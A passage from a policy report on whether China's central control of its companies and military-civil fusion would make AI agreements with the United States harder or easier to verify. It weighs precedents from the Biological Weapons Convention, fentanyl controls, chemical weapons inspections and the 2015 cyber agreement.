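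Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls also continue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

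### Does central control help or hurt?

Sceptics argue that military-civil fusion makes Chinese commitments impossible to verify, because the same companies, universities and data centres can serve civilian and military customers. The Soviet Union is a good precedent for this argument. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a huge secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, and cheating was easier because one government controlled both the laboratories and the secrecy around them.

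To apply this to AI, sceptics would need to show that hidden cooperation with the PLA would defeat the particular agreement being discussed. Secretly giving the army a copy of a model would break a promise to keep the model from it, but would do much less damage to a limit on training. Sceptics would also need to show that military-civil fusion makes inspection harder than a strict separation of military and civilian work would. Fusion might make inspection easier, since inspectors are more likely to be let into a commercial data centre that does some army work than into a military base.

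Others see central control as an advantage, because Beijing can order every developer to comply, while Washington would have to get the same requirement through Congress and the courts. China's record gives this view some support. Xi promised Trump in 2018 to put all fentanyl-type drugs under legal control, and China did so in May 2019. Direct shipments to the United States fell sharply, although Chinese suppliers sold the ingredients to Mexican gangs instead. China has also hosted hundreds of international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, many of them at commercial plants.

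A closer but less encouraging precedent is the 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets. Like a promise not to take model weights, it covered the conduct of the state's own agencies. It had no inspectors. Chinese intrusions fell for a time, but the security company FireEye traced the start of the decline to mid-2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking it. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, recalls the optimism of that period and hears less of it now.

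Beijing's ability to discipline its companies is therefore not enough to show that it would be a reliable partner on AI. Anyone making that case would also need to show that the Central Military Commission accepts the same limits as the developers, and that a Chinese engineer could answer an inspector's questions about the PLA without going to prison. The incident channel could provide some early evidence if either government ever used it to report an accident with a model that its own armed forces were running.
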